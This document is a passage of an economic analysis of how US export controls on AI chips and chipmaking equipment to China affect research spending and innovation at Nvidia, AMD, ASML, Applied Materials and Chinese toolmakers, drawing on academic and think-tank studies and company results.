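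The result could easily reverse for AI chips. Goettler and Gordon found that if enough first-time buyers were entering the market, Intel would innovate more slowly without AMD, because it could sell to newcomers without tempting existing owners to upgrade. Competition also speeds innovation in their model when buyers care a lot about quality and little about price. AI developers are adding chips to their data centres as well as replacing old ones, and the leading laboratories will pay a great deal for better performance. So competition from AMD's and Google's chips probably makes Nvidia innovate faster.

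It is less clear how a ban on Chinese sales affects that pressure. When Goettler and Gordon simulated giving Intel exclusive access to part of the market, innovation was highest when Intel had half the market to itself, at 4.8 per cent above the rate with AMD competing everywhere. That result has limited relevance to China, where a ban keeps out the leader and reserves the market for firms that are behind. In another, more relevant simulation, a lagging firm that can't learn enough from the leader's work eventually stops trying, and the leader then slows down as well. A protected home market could keep Huawei competing when it would otherwise have given up. Huawei would still have to sell competitive chips outside China before Nvidia felt much pressure, and for now its output is small compared with Nvidia's.

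Some economists think innovation rises with competition up to a point and then falls, tracing an upside-down U on a graph. Philippe Aghion and co-authors modelled this in 2005. In their model, firms with equally good technology innovate to get ahead of each other, and fiercer competition gives them more reason to do so. But it also reduces the profit a lagging firm would earn by catching up, so that firm tries less hard. Where competition is weak, firms usually have equally good technology, and more competition speeds up innovation. Where competition is already strong, one firm is usually ahead, and more competition mainly discourages the one behind.

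Goettler and Gordon object that the leader in the 2005 model never innovates. They adapted their own model to resemble the 2005 model, with goods that don't last, but allowed the leader to do research. The leader then innovated faster as competition increased, and the inverted U disappeared. This objection is serious for AI chips because Nvidia has been well ahead and has kept innovating. The inverted-U argument therefore gives little reason to expect Nvidia to innovate faster if it faces less competition.

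### What research spending buys in better chips

A fall in research spending slows the frontier only to the extent that the spending would have produced better chips, and improving a chip now takes far more research than it used to. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) treat an industry's rate of improvement as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. They applied this to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows by about 35 per cent a year. To estimate how many researchers the industry's money could have hired, they divided the total research spending of 30 chip firms and 11 toolmakers by the wages of skilled workers. That number was 18 times as high in 2014 as in 1971, but chips were still improving at about the same rate. Each researcher was therefore contributing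 about an eighteenth as much, a decline of 6.8 per cent a year.

The figure is 8 instead of 18 if Bloom and colleagues count only the share of each firm's research spending that its patents link to semiconductors, and 26 on one of their broader measures. All three figures imply a steep decline in research productivity. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that this is unsurprising, correctly noting that a doubling today adds vastly more transistors than one in 1970 did. But AI developers generally need computing power to grow by large multiples, so the research required for each doubling is what matters to them. A more important limitation is that Moore's law covers only transistors, while AI chips also improve through better designs, memory and connections. Research on those may be more productive.

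These figures give a rough idea of how much a loss of research would slow improvement in chips. If the whole industry did 10 per cent less research than it otherwise would in every future year, improvement would initially drop from 35 per cent a year to 31.5 per cent, and a doubling would take about 2.2 years instead of 2.

The eventual delay depends on why research is becoming less productive. If firms have already found the easier ideas, an industry that has progressed less has more of them left, so its researchers are more productive than they would have been, which makes up for some of the lost spending. The industry has had to increase its research by about 6.8 per cent a year to keep up the pace, so a 10 per cent cut reduces research to the amount it would have done about a year and a half earlier. Chips would eventually follow the same path about a year and a half late, but the delay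 would grow slowly, reaching five months after five years and nine months after ten. If research instead becomes less productive with time, regardless of what the industry has discovered, the delay keeps growing, reaching six months after five years and a year after ten.

Duplicated research would shorten all these delays, because if several firms are working on the same problem, one can stop without much effect on when somebody solves it. Bloom and colleagues therefore also consider a case in which doubling research less than doubles the flow of ideas, though their main calculations leave duplication out.

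### How far the findings apply to AI chips

In the studies of medicines, demand grew because more people needed a drug or had money to spend on it. A ban on sales to China leaves Chinese demand for AI chips in place but splits the world market between separate groups of suppliers. By the earlier formula, this could slow the frontier even if total research spending stays the same. Suppose one firm expects sales of $100 billion and spends $18 billion on research. After a ban, it expects $80 billion and spends $14.4 billion, while a Chinese firm takes over the other $20 billion of sales and spends $3.6 billion. The total is still $18 billion, but if the Chinese firm spends its share on catching up, research spending at the frontier has fallen by a fifth.

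While the AI boom lasts, the leader may avoid that loss by selling the chips to other customers. But rapid growth doesn't by itself rule out an effect, because Nvidia's research budget could double and still be smaller than it would have been with Chinese customers as well.

A boom could also weaken the link between sales and research. A firm with more promising projects than engineers to work on them can't do much more research when its market grows, and it may not do much less if its market shrinks a little. The gap between Acemoglu and Linn's two sets of estimates matters here because a drug company can respond to an ageing population by moving scientists from antibiotics to heart disease, but a chip designer that already has most of its engineers working on AI has few others to move. The chip designer's response may therefore be closer to the low elasticities for total research than to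 1.

Nvidia's dominance makes the drug evidence harder to apply to AI chips. In Acemoglu and Linn's model, the firm with the best drug does no research and all the innovation comes from firms trying to replace it, which doesn't describe the AI chip industry. The French evidence covers established companies, and the strongest ones responded most, which is a reason to expect a larger effect at Nvidia. But most of the French firms were far smaller than Nvidia. The innovating exporters averaged 215 employees, and a new foreign customer could change what a firm of that size could afford to attempt.

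The changes in market size in these studies were also mostly modest, and firms could foresee the demographic ones decades ahead. Losing the Chinese market is a large and sudden change, but governments can reverse it. A chip designer has more reason to continue its research if it expects to sell there again in three years than if it expects to be excluded permanently.

For a leading chip designer, an elasticity of innovation to expected sales of between 0.2 and 1 seems reasonable. The French estimates are higher, but they exclude effects shared by all firms in an industry, and patent counts include minor inventions as well as major ones. With an elasticity in that range, a designer that permanently lost 10 per cent of its expected sales would innovate 2 to 10 per cent less. If every chip firm and toolmaker lost the same share of sales, and the slower industry still had easier ideas left to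 find, chips would be about one to five months behind after five years. The delay would be shorter if only some firms lost sales, and close to zero if other customers bought everything that China could not.

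## Chip designers: lost Chinese sales, research spending and where the chips went

A chip designer that loses its Chinese customers loses research money only if nobody else buys the chips. ITIF's estimate of the damage leaves out the possibility that other customers will buy them. Studies of American firms that lost Chinese customers mostly support ITIF's pessimism about revenue, but Nvidia's recent results look very different.

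### How ITIF gets to $14 billion

ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* estimates that American chip firms would cut research spending by about $14 billion, from $56 billion, if they lost all their sales to China. The world bought $631 billion of chips in 2024, and China accounted for 24 per cent of that. American firms supplied about half of what China bought, earning $77 billion. The estimate multiplies that $77 billion by 17.7 per cent, the share of revenue the industry spends on research.

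American firms earned $318 billion worldwide, 24 per cent of it from China. If research is always the same share of revenue, losing the Chinese sales must cut research by 24 per cent, whether that share is 10 per cent or 30. Because the model assumes that research follows sales, its result isn't evidence that it does.

The table shows how much the results depend on this assumption. The first two columns of figures follow ITIF's four scenarios. The last two replace the fixed share with weaker responses, with elasticities of 0.5 and 0.2.

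| Share of Chinese revenue lost | Lost sales | Lost research, fixed share | Lost research, elasticity 0.5 | Lost research, elasticity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | $76.7 billion | $13.6 billion | $7.2 billion | $3.0 billion |
| 50 per cent | $38.4 billion | $6.8 billion | $3.5 billion | $1.4 billion |
| 25 per cent | $19.2 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.7 billion | $0.7 billion |
| 10 per cent (ITIF's Entity List case) | $7.7 billion | $1.4 billion | $0.7 billion | $0.3 billion |

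The top row also covers far more than AI chips. About $20 billion of the lost sales are memory chips, nearly $10 billion are analogue chips, and the total also includes sensors and the simple components that switch power on and off. AI processors are part of the $26 billion for logic chips, a category that also includes many products unrelated to AI. This breakdown is rough, because ITIF assumes that China buys the same mix of chips as the rest of the world.

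ITIF also assumes that the United States does not use the foreign direct product rule. That assumption fits AI chips badly, because Washington uses the rule to stop foreign factories from making advanced AI chips for China. Under ITIF's assumption, firms in South Korea, Europe, Taiwan and Japan can take over most of the lost business, and Chinese firms gain only $9 billion of the $77 billion. For advanced AI chips, Chinese designers would pick up a much larger share of whatever business Nvidia and AMD lost.

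The AI boom has also made ITIF's figures out of date. In its model, the entire American chip industry earns $396 billion a year after five years if trade with China continues normally. Nvidia alone was earning at a rate of $463 billion a year by October 2026. An industry growing that fast could lose more in Chinese sales and still have far more money for research than ITIF expected.

### What happened to firms that lost Chinese customers

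Macchiavelli's argument that American firms struggle to replace Chinese customers rests on a study he co-wrote for the New York Fed. In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) gathered the dates on which the US government added Chinese organisations to three export-control lists, including the Entity List. They used a database of business relationships to identify each organisation's American suppliers. They compared those suppliers with American firms of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no newly listed customer. The comparison ran from three years before a listing to three years after it.

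The suppliers' shares quickly fell 2.5 per cent more than movements in the wider market would explain, and did not recover within 20 days. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, or about $130 billion across all 156. Revenue then fell 8.6 per cent and employment 6.6 per cent relative to the comparison firms. Banks made fewer term loans to the suppliers and charged them higher interest. Capital spending did not fall significantly.

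Crosignani and colleagues did not measure research spending, and their other results give mixed evidence about it. The researchers suggest that capital spending held up because the controls left firms' long-term opportunities mostly intact. That would be a reason to protect research too, since it also pays off over many years. But salaries make up much of a research budget, and these firms were cutting staff.

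The fall in share prices may be the best guide to incentives, because it reflects the profits investors expect over many years. If expected sales also fell by 2.5 per cent, an elasticity between 0.2 and 1 would imply 0.5 to 2.5 per cent less innovation at the affected firms. That is far below the 24 per cent in ITIF's largest scenario, though most of these suppliers lost only some of their Chinese customers.

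The study's 2.5 per cent fall and $130 billion are averages over 250 events between 2010 and 2022, and the suppliers came from many industries, so the study also doesn't test the October 2022 chip rules. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* wrongly presents both figures as the response of American chip firms to the announcement on 7 October 2022. For chip firms specifically, CSIS reports that an index of 30 large semiconductor companies fell 8 per cent after that announcement and 3 per cent after the October 2023 update. Other news may have contributed to both falls. The index later recovered, but enthusiasm about AI was pushing the same shares up, so the recovery doesn't show that the rules were harmless.

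One preliminary study, Liu, Ruan and Zheng's *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* (2025), did measure research spending. It also followed American suppliers whose Chinese customers were added to the Entity List. About a third of the suppliers made semiconductors or related devices. Their revenue fell, but their ratio of research spending to sales stayed about the same, so research spending must have fallen roughly in proportion. This is the most direct support for ITIF's fixed share. The suppliers' patents also became less valuable and were cited less. Anwar, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Export controls and innovation performance*, likewise found that Entity List restrictions harmed innovation at American suppliers.

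Liu and colleagues also looked at all American firms in the suppliers' broad industries and found that patent value had fallen there by at least as much as at the suppliers themselves. The ratio of research to sales fell too, although revenue did not change significantly. They interpret this as harm spreading from the suppliers to the rest of the industry. But something unrelated to the controls could have reduced patent value throughout those industries, which would also explain part of the suppliers' losses.

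Export controls can reduce sales to customers they do not restrict. Crosignani and colleagues found that affected suppliers also dropped unlisted Chinese customers, perhaps because they feared future listings or illegal resale. The suppliers did not gain new customers in the United States or allied countries to make up for the losses. In *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a US Census Bureau working paper, Basker and Kamal (2026) found a similar effect after the United States restricted exports to Russia in 2014. Affected American firms became less likely to sell the restricted goods to Russia, but they also exported less of their other products and sold less to other countries. Their average payroll fell. Russia in 2014 was a very different market from China today, and payroll does not measure research spending. Still, the fall in exports to other countries suggests that firms could not easily find other buyers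 for restricted goods.

The only comparison limited to leading chip companies found the opposite pattern. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* sorted 30 companies by whether their managers had told investors that the controls affected them, then compared research spending in the two years before and after each set of controls. After the October 2022 rules, research spending rose by an average of 68 per cent at affected companies and 27 per cent at the others. After the 2019 restrictions on Huawei, it rose by about 30 per cent in both groups, while patent filings rose by 21 per cent at affected companies and 12 per cent at the others.

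This doesn't show that the 2022 rules encouraged research, because the AI boom could also explain the increase. Companies that sold the restricted AI chips or tools were likely to be in the affected group, and they were also about to benefit from the biggest boom in the industry's history. ChatGPT came out less than two months after the rules did. Without the controls, research at affected companies might have risen by 80 per cent, or by the same 68 per cent. Comparing them with the unaffected companies doesn't settle the question, because most of those companies weren't selling to the same boom. Andreas Schumacher, who wrote the CSIS study, gives the boom as a possible explanation, along with government subsidies and the large profits that leading chip firms already earned.

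The choice of companies may also make the results look too favourable. Schumacher used the members of a semiconductor index as of September 2024, near the end of the period, so a company that had shrunk too much to stay in the index would not appear. The comparison around 2019 is less affected by the AI problem, since selling to Huawei did not make a company an AI supplier. It showed no harm to research, but it covered only a handful of companies and did not adjust for their size, so it could easily have missed a loss of a few per cent.

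Together, these studies make it likely that an ordinary American supplier does somewhat less research after losing Chinese customers. They can't establish whether that applies to a company whose other customers are waiting for more chips than it can deliver.

### Nvidia's research budget

Nvidia is the most important case for the frontier and the hardest to fit into ITIF's model. Its quarterly revenue about doubled in a year, rising by $58.8 billion to $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026. The Deccan Chronicle reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China, all from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. Those sales were 2 per cent of the quarter's revenue, and the increase in revenue was about 24 times as large.

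Nvidia's operating expenses were $9.2 billion, which includes selling and administration as well as research. It therefore spent less than 8 per cent of its revenue on research, not the 17.7 per cent that ITIF uses for the industry. Even if research fell in proportion to sales, losing the $2.4 billion would reduce it by less than $200 million a quarter.

It might fall by less. Nvidia's operating expenses grew by 57 per cent over the year in which its revenue grew by 103 per cent. If research spending grew at the same rate as other operating expenses, it rose by roughly 0.6 per cent for each 1 per cent of additional revenue. This is only a rough guide, since revenue can jump in months while hiring good engineers takes longer.

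Nvidia isn't short of cash for research either. It had an operating profit of $77.5 billion in the quarter and returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through share buybacks and dividends. It could have doubled all its operating expenses and still paid shareholders almost $19 billion. In September its board authorised another $150 billion of buybacks. Lost Chinese sales could therefore reduce Nvidia's research only by weakening its incentive to invest in it.

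Nvidia also plans to spend more while assuming no Chinese revenue from data-centre processors. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026) reproduces the company's forecast for the following quarter, in which operating expenses rise to about $11 billion. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* that Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, raised the company's forecast of revenue growth for the year to January 2028 from 70 to 75 per cent.

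The $2.4 billion is what Nvidia sold under restrictions, not what it could have sold without them. Companies applied to sell China nearly four times as many Nvidia and AMD chips as the Commerce Department approved. Nvidia put the damage from the April 2025 restrictions on the H20, a deliberately weakened chip, at about $8 billion in a single quarter, when the whole company was much smaller. Chinese developers would presumably have spent more if they could have bought the best chips.

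The forgone market cannot be observed, but the next table shows how large it would have to be to matter. The table assumes that Nvidia could have made additional chips for China without taking any from other customers. It starts from the $113.4 billion left after subtracting the licensed Hopper sales and adds four possible amounts of Chinese business. The last column uses elasticities from 0.2 to 1.

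| Possible Chinese sales per quarter | Where the figure comes from | Share of Nvidia's revenue | Research lost if China buys nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.4 billion | Actual licensed sales | 2 per cent | 0.4 to 2 per cent |
| $8 billion | Nvidia's estimate of one quarter's loss in 2025 | 7 per cent | 1 to 7 per cent |
| $16 billion | The same loss, scaled up with Nvidia's later growth | 12 per cent | 3 to 12 per cent |
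| $36 billion | China buying 24 per cent of Nvidia's output, its share of the world chip market | 24 per cent | 5 to 24 per cent |

The third row seems the most reasonable guess if China could buy Nvidia's good chips but not its best, and the fourth if it faced no restrictions. Beijing's pressure on companies to buy Chinese chips would probably have kept sales below the level in the fourth row. Even so, a 5 or 10 per cent reduction in research at the world's leading chip designer would not be trivial.

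All these figures are upper limits because they assume Nvidia had chips to spare. If production was already at capacity, Chinese orders would mostly have displaced other customers' orders, and Nvidia's revenue would have been about the same.

Smaller designers are less able to absorb a loss. AMD took a charge of about $800 million in 2025 over the MI308, its chip for the Chinese market. That is a small fraction of what Nvidia lost, but unlike Nvidia, AMD doesn't have tens of billions of dollars left over every quarter. If the controls leave any American AI chip designer without enough cash to maintain its research, it is more likely to be one of Nvidia's competitors than Nvidia itself. That could also affect the frontier, since Nvidia would face weaker competition.

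### When a chip withheld from China goes to someone else

Redirection is easiest when the supply of some part, rather than demand, limits how many chips a designer can sell. For example, an H200 uses six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and a B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, uses eight. If memory is the limit, cancelling 400 H200s for China lets Nvidia make 300 more B200s for other customers, provided it can also get the processors. Together, those B200s would have about 1.7 times the computing power of the 400 H200s and would sell for more. The same can happen with factory time and advanced packaging, because chips for China and chips for other countries draw on the same supply of both.

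None of this helps a designer whose other customers already have all the chips they want. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* estimated that Qualcomm, which makes processors for phones, could lose more than $10 billion of revenue in 2024 because it could no longer supply Huawei. Other phone makers buy only enough processors for the phones they expect to sell, so they would have little use for the ones Huawei can no longer buy unless they also took over its customers. The firms that Crosignani and colleagues studied were probably in a similar position, which would explain why they didn't find new buyers.

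AI chips have usually been closer to the memory example, but Nvidia failed to redirect many of the H20s it had already made or ordered when the April 2025 restrictions arrived. Customers elsewhere could buy much better chips. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and supplier commitments. In the next quarter it sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China, a small part of what it had expected to sell to Chinese companies.

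Even then, Nvidia found other uses for some of the materials, which is partly why the charge came out below the $5.5 billion it had first expected. Nvidia was stuck with the finished H20s, but it could use factory time not yet committed to them for other products. A sudden ban on a chip made for one country therefore wastes more than a ban the designer can see coming.

The H200 is easier to redirect, because Nvidia designed it for customers everywhere. But by late 2026 the largest buyers were installing Vera Rubin, which is two generations newer, so Nvidia might have to discount any H200s that China turned down. There is little direct evidence on who took the H200s that Nvidia stopped sending to China in November. Nvidia's forecast that revenue would rise to $130 billion the next quarter without China is some evidence of waiting customers. That quarter has an extra week, so revenue per week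 would grow by only about 4 per cent. The increase would still more than replace the Hopper sales to China, but it isn't clear from the forecast whether the additional revenue comes from the same memory and factory time.

The US government had not opened the Chinese market to the leading Blackwell chips, so Nvidia could plan from the start to sell all of them to other customers. It therefore had no stock of unsaleable chips and no sudden gap in revenue. If those customers bought everything Nvidia could produce, the restriction cost it very little in sales, even though Chinese companies would gladly have bought Blackwells too.

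Several signs suggest that supply limited AI chip sales in 2026. Haas said in September that short supply was holding back revenue from AI chips. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing, shows that Nvidia's commitments to buy from suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter. The new total equals more than three years of production costs at the current rate, and a company would be unlikely to commit to that much if it had trouble finding buyers. According to TechPowerUp, Nvidia also announced plans with Amkor, Ibiden, Unimicron and other suppliers to expand production. These companies package and test chips or make the boards that chips sit on, which suggests that the shortage extended well beyond TSMC's factories.

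Most of the chips went to a few very large customers. In the October quarter, the biggest cloud companies accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue. The other $47.5 billion, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, came from smaller AI cloud providers, industrial companies and other businesses. Some of this capacity goes to the leading laboratories. For example, Nvidia said it had expanded Anthropic's access to Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips through cloud providers. But a chip withheld from China could just as well go to a company that doesn't do frontier research, such as a bank that uses it for customer service.

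A redirected chip could also serve a Chinese company that rented it in Malaysia, so part of the apparent redirection only moved the hardware to another country. Nvidia still made the sale, and the Chinese developer still had most of the computing power. The new American limits on renting should reduce these rentals. If the chip shortage continues, other customers will probably take the chips, and Nvidia will again lose little. If the shortage eases, Nvidia could lose sales that it had kept under the earlier restrictions.

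The restrictions probably cost Nvidia some profit even when it sold every chip it could get made. With Chinese companies also bidding, it could have charged its other customers more or asked them to pay further in advance. But with a gross margin of 75 per cent and customers still waiting, Nvidia doesn't seem to have needed the extra bidders to make new chips worth developing.

The effect on new capacity over several years is harder to estimate. If Chinese companies had been free to buy, Nvidia might have committed to even more than $390 billion, and its suppliers might have built more. How much more depends on what limits the expansion. If suppliers are already building as fast as they can get machines, power and skilled workers, Chinese orders would only have made the queue longer. If they are holding back because they fear the boom will end, a large additional market might have persuaded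 them to build more.

Those commitments would become a burden if AI spending fell. Nvidia would owe its suppliers for chips and parts that its existing customers no longer wanted, and it could not sell them in China. Chinese revenue would then matter far more to its research than it does now. The restrictions cost chip designers least during a boom, so evidence from 2023 to 2026 almost certainly understates what they would cost in a slump.

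## Makers of chipmaking tools: dependence on China and the risk of being replaced

Toolmakers depend on China far more than Nvidia does. Licensed sales to China were 2 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in the October 2026 quarter. Applied Materials (2026), the largest American toolmaker, reported that China provided 28 per cent of its revenue in the quarter to July 2026. That share peaked at 45 per cent at the start of its 2024 financial year, according to Asianet Newsable.

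More of the industry also depends on the toolmakers' research than on any one chip designer's. An AI developer disappointed by Nvidia's next chip can buy from AMD or rent from Google, though TSMC makes the chips for all three companies. TSMC, Samsung and Intel all buy their EUV machines from ASML, so if ASML's research slows, every leading factory eventually gets worse machines than it would have had, or gets equally good ones later.

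Chipmaking machines stay in use for many years, so a factory owner that expects a ban can buy several years' worth in advance. The supplier then keeps earning money from repairs and upgrades. These made up €8.2 billion of ASML's €32.7 billion in sales in 2025, according to ASML's *Financial performance*.

### Why sales to China rose after the controls

CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* lists equipment makers among the firms that lost substantial revenue soon after the October 2022 rules. Any such loss was brief, and China's share of toolmakers' sales reached a record in 2024, according to the two largest companies' accounts. ICT Business' *ASML Expects Orders to Surge in 2026* gives China's share of ASML's sales for 2024 and 2025, and edgar.tools' *APPLIED MATERIALS INC /DE* compiles Applied's research spending up to 2025. Applied's financial year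 ends in October, and the research figures for 2026 assume that both companies kept spending at about their latest quarterly rate.

| Year | China's share of ASML's machine sales | ASML's research spending | China's share of Applied's revenue | Applied's research spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 16 per cent | €2.5 billion | 33 per cent | $2.5 billion |
| 2022 | 14 per cent | €3.3 billion | 28 per cent | $2.8 billion |
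| 2023 | 29 per cent | €4.0 billion | 27 per cent | $3.1 billion |
| 2024 | 41 per cent | €4.3 billion | 37 per cent | $3.2 billion |
| 2025 | 33 per cent | €4.7 billion | 30 per cent | $3.6 billion |
| 2026 | about 20 per cent (of all sales) | about €5 billion | 28 per cent (July quarter) | about $4.2 billion |

The pattern was the same at Lam Research and KLA. According to their annual reports, China accounted for roughly a quarter of revenue in the year to June 2023, more than 40 per cent the next year and about a third the year after. China also accounted for more than 40 per cent of Tokyo Electron's sales in the year to March 2024. All three companies increased their research spending over the period.

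CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, by Gregory Allen, compiles figures for toolmakers in the United States, the Netherlands, Japan and China. Allen attributes the surge in Chinese purchases mainly to stockpiling. The US government had said it would update the controls every year, so Chinese factories bought machines while they still could. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, said Chinese customers would probably buy less soon because they were struggling to "digest" what they already had. A Lam executive described similar behaviour a month later. Allen infers that many of the machines had not yet been installed.

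ASML has given a less worrying explanation: it had "underserved" China before 2022 and was left with a large backlog, according to heise's *Lithography systems*. This could well explain part of the rise at ASML, which had more orders than it could meet in those years. But it doesn't explain why customers would leave machines uninstalled, or why Lam saw the same thing.

Stockpiling makes the early effect of a restriction on suppliers look better than it is. Suppose a Chinese factory planned to buy 10 machines a year for four years, but fear of a ban leads it to buy 20 in each of the first two years and none afterward. Its supplier's sales to it double for two years, although the four-year total hasn't changed. Anyone who measured only those two years would conclude that the controls had helped the supplier. Some of the growth in research that Schumacher found at affected chip companies after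 2022 may have come from sales like these.

The expected slump has been mild so far. In October 2025 ASML (2025) forecast that its Chinese sales would "decline significantly" in 2026. At the start of 2026 it expected total sales of €34 billion to €39 billion. A 20 per cent Chinese share would have been about €7 billion to €8 billion. By July ASML (2026) had raised its forecast for total sales to between €43 billion and €45 billion. TMTPost's *阿斯麦CFO：2026年中国大陆市场销售额占比预计维持在20%左右，相比此前预期没有变化* (2026) reports that the company still expected China's share to be about 20 per cent, or nearly €9 billion. Machine sales to China were about €9 billion in 2024 and €8 billion in 2025. The 2026 figure also includes servicing, so machine sales have probably fallen somewhat.

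Applied's revenue from China has also fallen less than China's share of its total revenue. Chinese revenue was $2,506 million in the July 2026 quarter, only 2 per cent lower than a year earlier, while revenue from everywhere else grew by 39 per cent. Some of the continuing Chinese demand may be a new round of stockpiling before the MATCH Act, though Chinese companies are also building factories that need the machines.

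### What losing China would do to research

Both companies have kept increasing their research spending as China's share of their sales has fallen. Applied spent 22 per cent more on research in the July 2026 quarter than a year earlier, while its revenue from China fell slightly. From 2021 to 2025, its research spending grew by 44 per cent and its revenue by 23 per cent. ASML's research spending rose 9.2 per cent in 2025 while its sales rose 15.6 per cent, or about 0.6 per cent for each 1 per cent of additional sales, which is close to the rough figure for Nvidia.

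Neither company is short of cash. ASML returned €8.5 billion to shareholders in 2025, nearly twice what it spent on research. Kwon (2026) reports in *어플라이드, 4분기 매출 104억달러 '역대 최대'…전년比 53%↑* that Applied returned $4.75 billion in the year to October 2026, after revenue grew by 21 per cent to $34.45 billion. As with Nvidia, losing Chinese sales would reduce research mainly by weakening the incentive to do it.

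But the toolmakers have far more to lose than Nvidia. If China bought nothing and no other customer took its place, elasticities from 0.2 to 1 would imply 4 to 20 per cent less research at ASML and 6 to 28 per cent less at Applied. The restrictions have had a much smaller effect so far. In November 2025 Applied expected wider controls to reduce its revenue by $600 million over the following year, according to Parameter. That is less than 2 per cent of the revenue it went on to earn.

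Other customers may replace much of the loss. Roger Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer, told analysts in July 2024 that the company forecasts its long-term sales from worldwide demand for silicon wafers and doesn't model China separately. On this reasoning, if a Chinese factory can't make a chip, a factory in Taiwan or South Korea will make it instead and will need the machine. Allen also concludes that the controls changed where toolmakers sell their advanced machines without reducing total demand much.

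The AI boom has strengthened this argument. Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up with AI* (2026) reports that ASML's sales reached €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 55 per cent more than a year earlier. Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026) reports that the company had begun discussing orders for 2030. ASML's sales forecast for 2026 already reaches the bottom of the range it set in 2024 for 2030.

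Redirecting sales to other countries works less well for older machines. China now mainly buys tools for mature processes, which make chips for cars and appliances. ASML found that demand for these tools outside China was weak in 2025, and Allen notes that companies elsewhere hesitate to build mature-process factories because they fear Chinese overcapacity. If a ban covered older machines too, toolmakers might wait years for the demand to reappear in another country.

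That loss would probably matter less to the frontier than its size suggests. ASML develops better EUV machines for customers such as TSMC and SK Hynix, and it has never been able to sell one to China. Sales of older machines help pay for that work but have little effect on whether it is worth doing. The effect is less clear for ASML's immersion machines, the most capable DUV type, which print through a thin layer of water. Chinese factories use them for their most advanced chips, and leading factories elsewhere use them alongside EUV. ASML can make about 130 in 2026 and plans to increase that capacity by 30 per cent for 2027. If Congress cut off Chinese buyers, ASML might expand more slowly, and buyers in other countries would then wait longer for machines if their demand later surged.

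### China's toolmakers

A Chinese competitor could do more lasting damage than a few years of lost orders, because customers might not return even if the restrictions ended. Like Miller, Allen argues that China's push for self-sufficiency began before the controls. In 2015 a technical roadmap for Made in China 2025 set targets for individual machines, including domestic immersion lithography before 2025 and EUV before 2030. The state's main chip fund invested in AMEC that year, and Naura received $1.3 billion of state support in 2021.

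Allen also points out that China's greatest successes came in areas without controls. The United States never restricted exports of the equipment for making silicon solar cells, yet China came to dominate both the cells and the equipment. Naura makes machines for both solar cells and chips, and Allen thinks it has done less well in chips because chipmaking machines are much more complex. China can therefore replace foreign suppliers even without export controls, though controls may still affect whether it does.

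Allen accepts that the controls made China's government and companies keener on Chinese tools. In 2019 Yangtze Memory, a leading Chinese chipmaker, had more than 800 people working full-time on removing American technology, including staff at its suppliers. No significant American control applied to the company at the time. It acted because it had seen Washington cut off ZTE, a telecommunications company, from American chips in 2018. This fits Wang's argument that fear of a cutoff gave Chinese suppliers willing customers. It also suggests that loosening the rules now wouldn't take those customers away.

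The 2022 rules also hurt Chinese toolmakers, which could no longer legally buy American parts or hire American experts, both of which had helped them grow. Allen found that research spending at eight listed Chinese toolmakers grew very rapidly before 2022 and somewhat more slowly afterwards, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the controls started the boom. But these figures exclude Huawei's secretive equipment business, and stockpiling of foreign machines may have temporarily reduced orders for Chinese ones.

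In 2023 Chinese toolmakers still supplied only 9.6 per cent of the equipment that factories in China bought, though the research firm Bernstein put the share at 15 per cent. Shivakumar and colleagues' figures of 25 per cent for 2024 and 35 per cent for 2025 probably come from a different method, since a jump from 10 to 25 per cent in a year is implausible. Company accounts clearly show growth, however. Between 2021 and 2024 revenue roughly tripled at both Naura, to about 30 billion yuan ($4 billion), and AMEC, to about 9 billion yuan, but Naura's revenue was still only about 15 per cent of Applied's.

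Almost all these gains have come inside China. Allen puts Chinese toolmakers' share of world supply at 3.2 per cent in 2023. China bought about a third of the world's equipment that year, so the toolmakers' 9.6 per cent share of the Chinese market accounts for practically all of their sales. AMEC had sold etching machines to TSMC, but *Nikkei Asia* reported in 2025 that TSMC was removing Chinese machines from its newest production lines in case American rules penalised it for using them.

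The shift inside China is still large enough to affect foreign toolmakers' research. If Chinese suppliers' share of their home market has risen by 20 to 25 percentage points and China buys a third of the world's equipment, then foreign toolmakers have lost 7 to 8 per cent of the world market. If the elasticity of research to market size is between 0.2 and 1, they would do roughly 1 to 8 per cent less research than otherwise. The controls are responsible for only part of this, because Beijing was trying to replace foreign tools anyway. Most of the lost sales were also of older kinds of machine.

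Chinese toolmakers are weakest in lithography. Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, said in October 2026 that they had made no significant progress and lacked motivation, according to Caixin. Fouquet has an interest in reassuring investors, but other evidence also points to a long gap. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine that could generate EUV light but had not yet produced a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took many years to get from a prototype at that stage to a machine that runs reliably all day in a factory.

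*ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, reports Dassen's warning that the MATCH Act would speed up Chinese development. The two ASML executives can both be right. Chinese factories have little reason to put up with inferior Chinese machines while they can buy immersion machines from ASML, and a ban would change that. The article also quotes Xiang Ligang, who heads a Chinese technology industry alliance and expects domestic lithography to become more competitive between 2028 and 2030. If he is right, a ban in 2027 would hurt Chinese chipmaking for a while, but ASML would lose customers for much longer.

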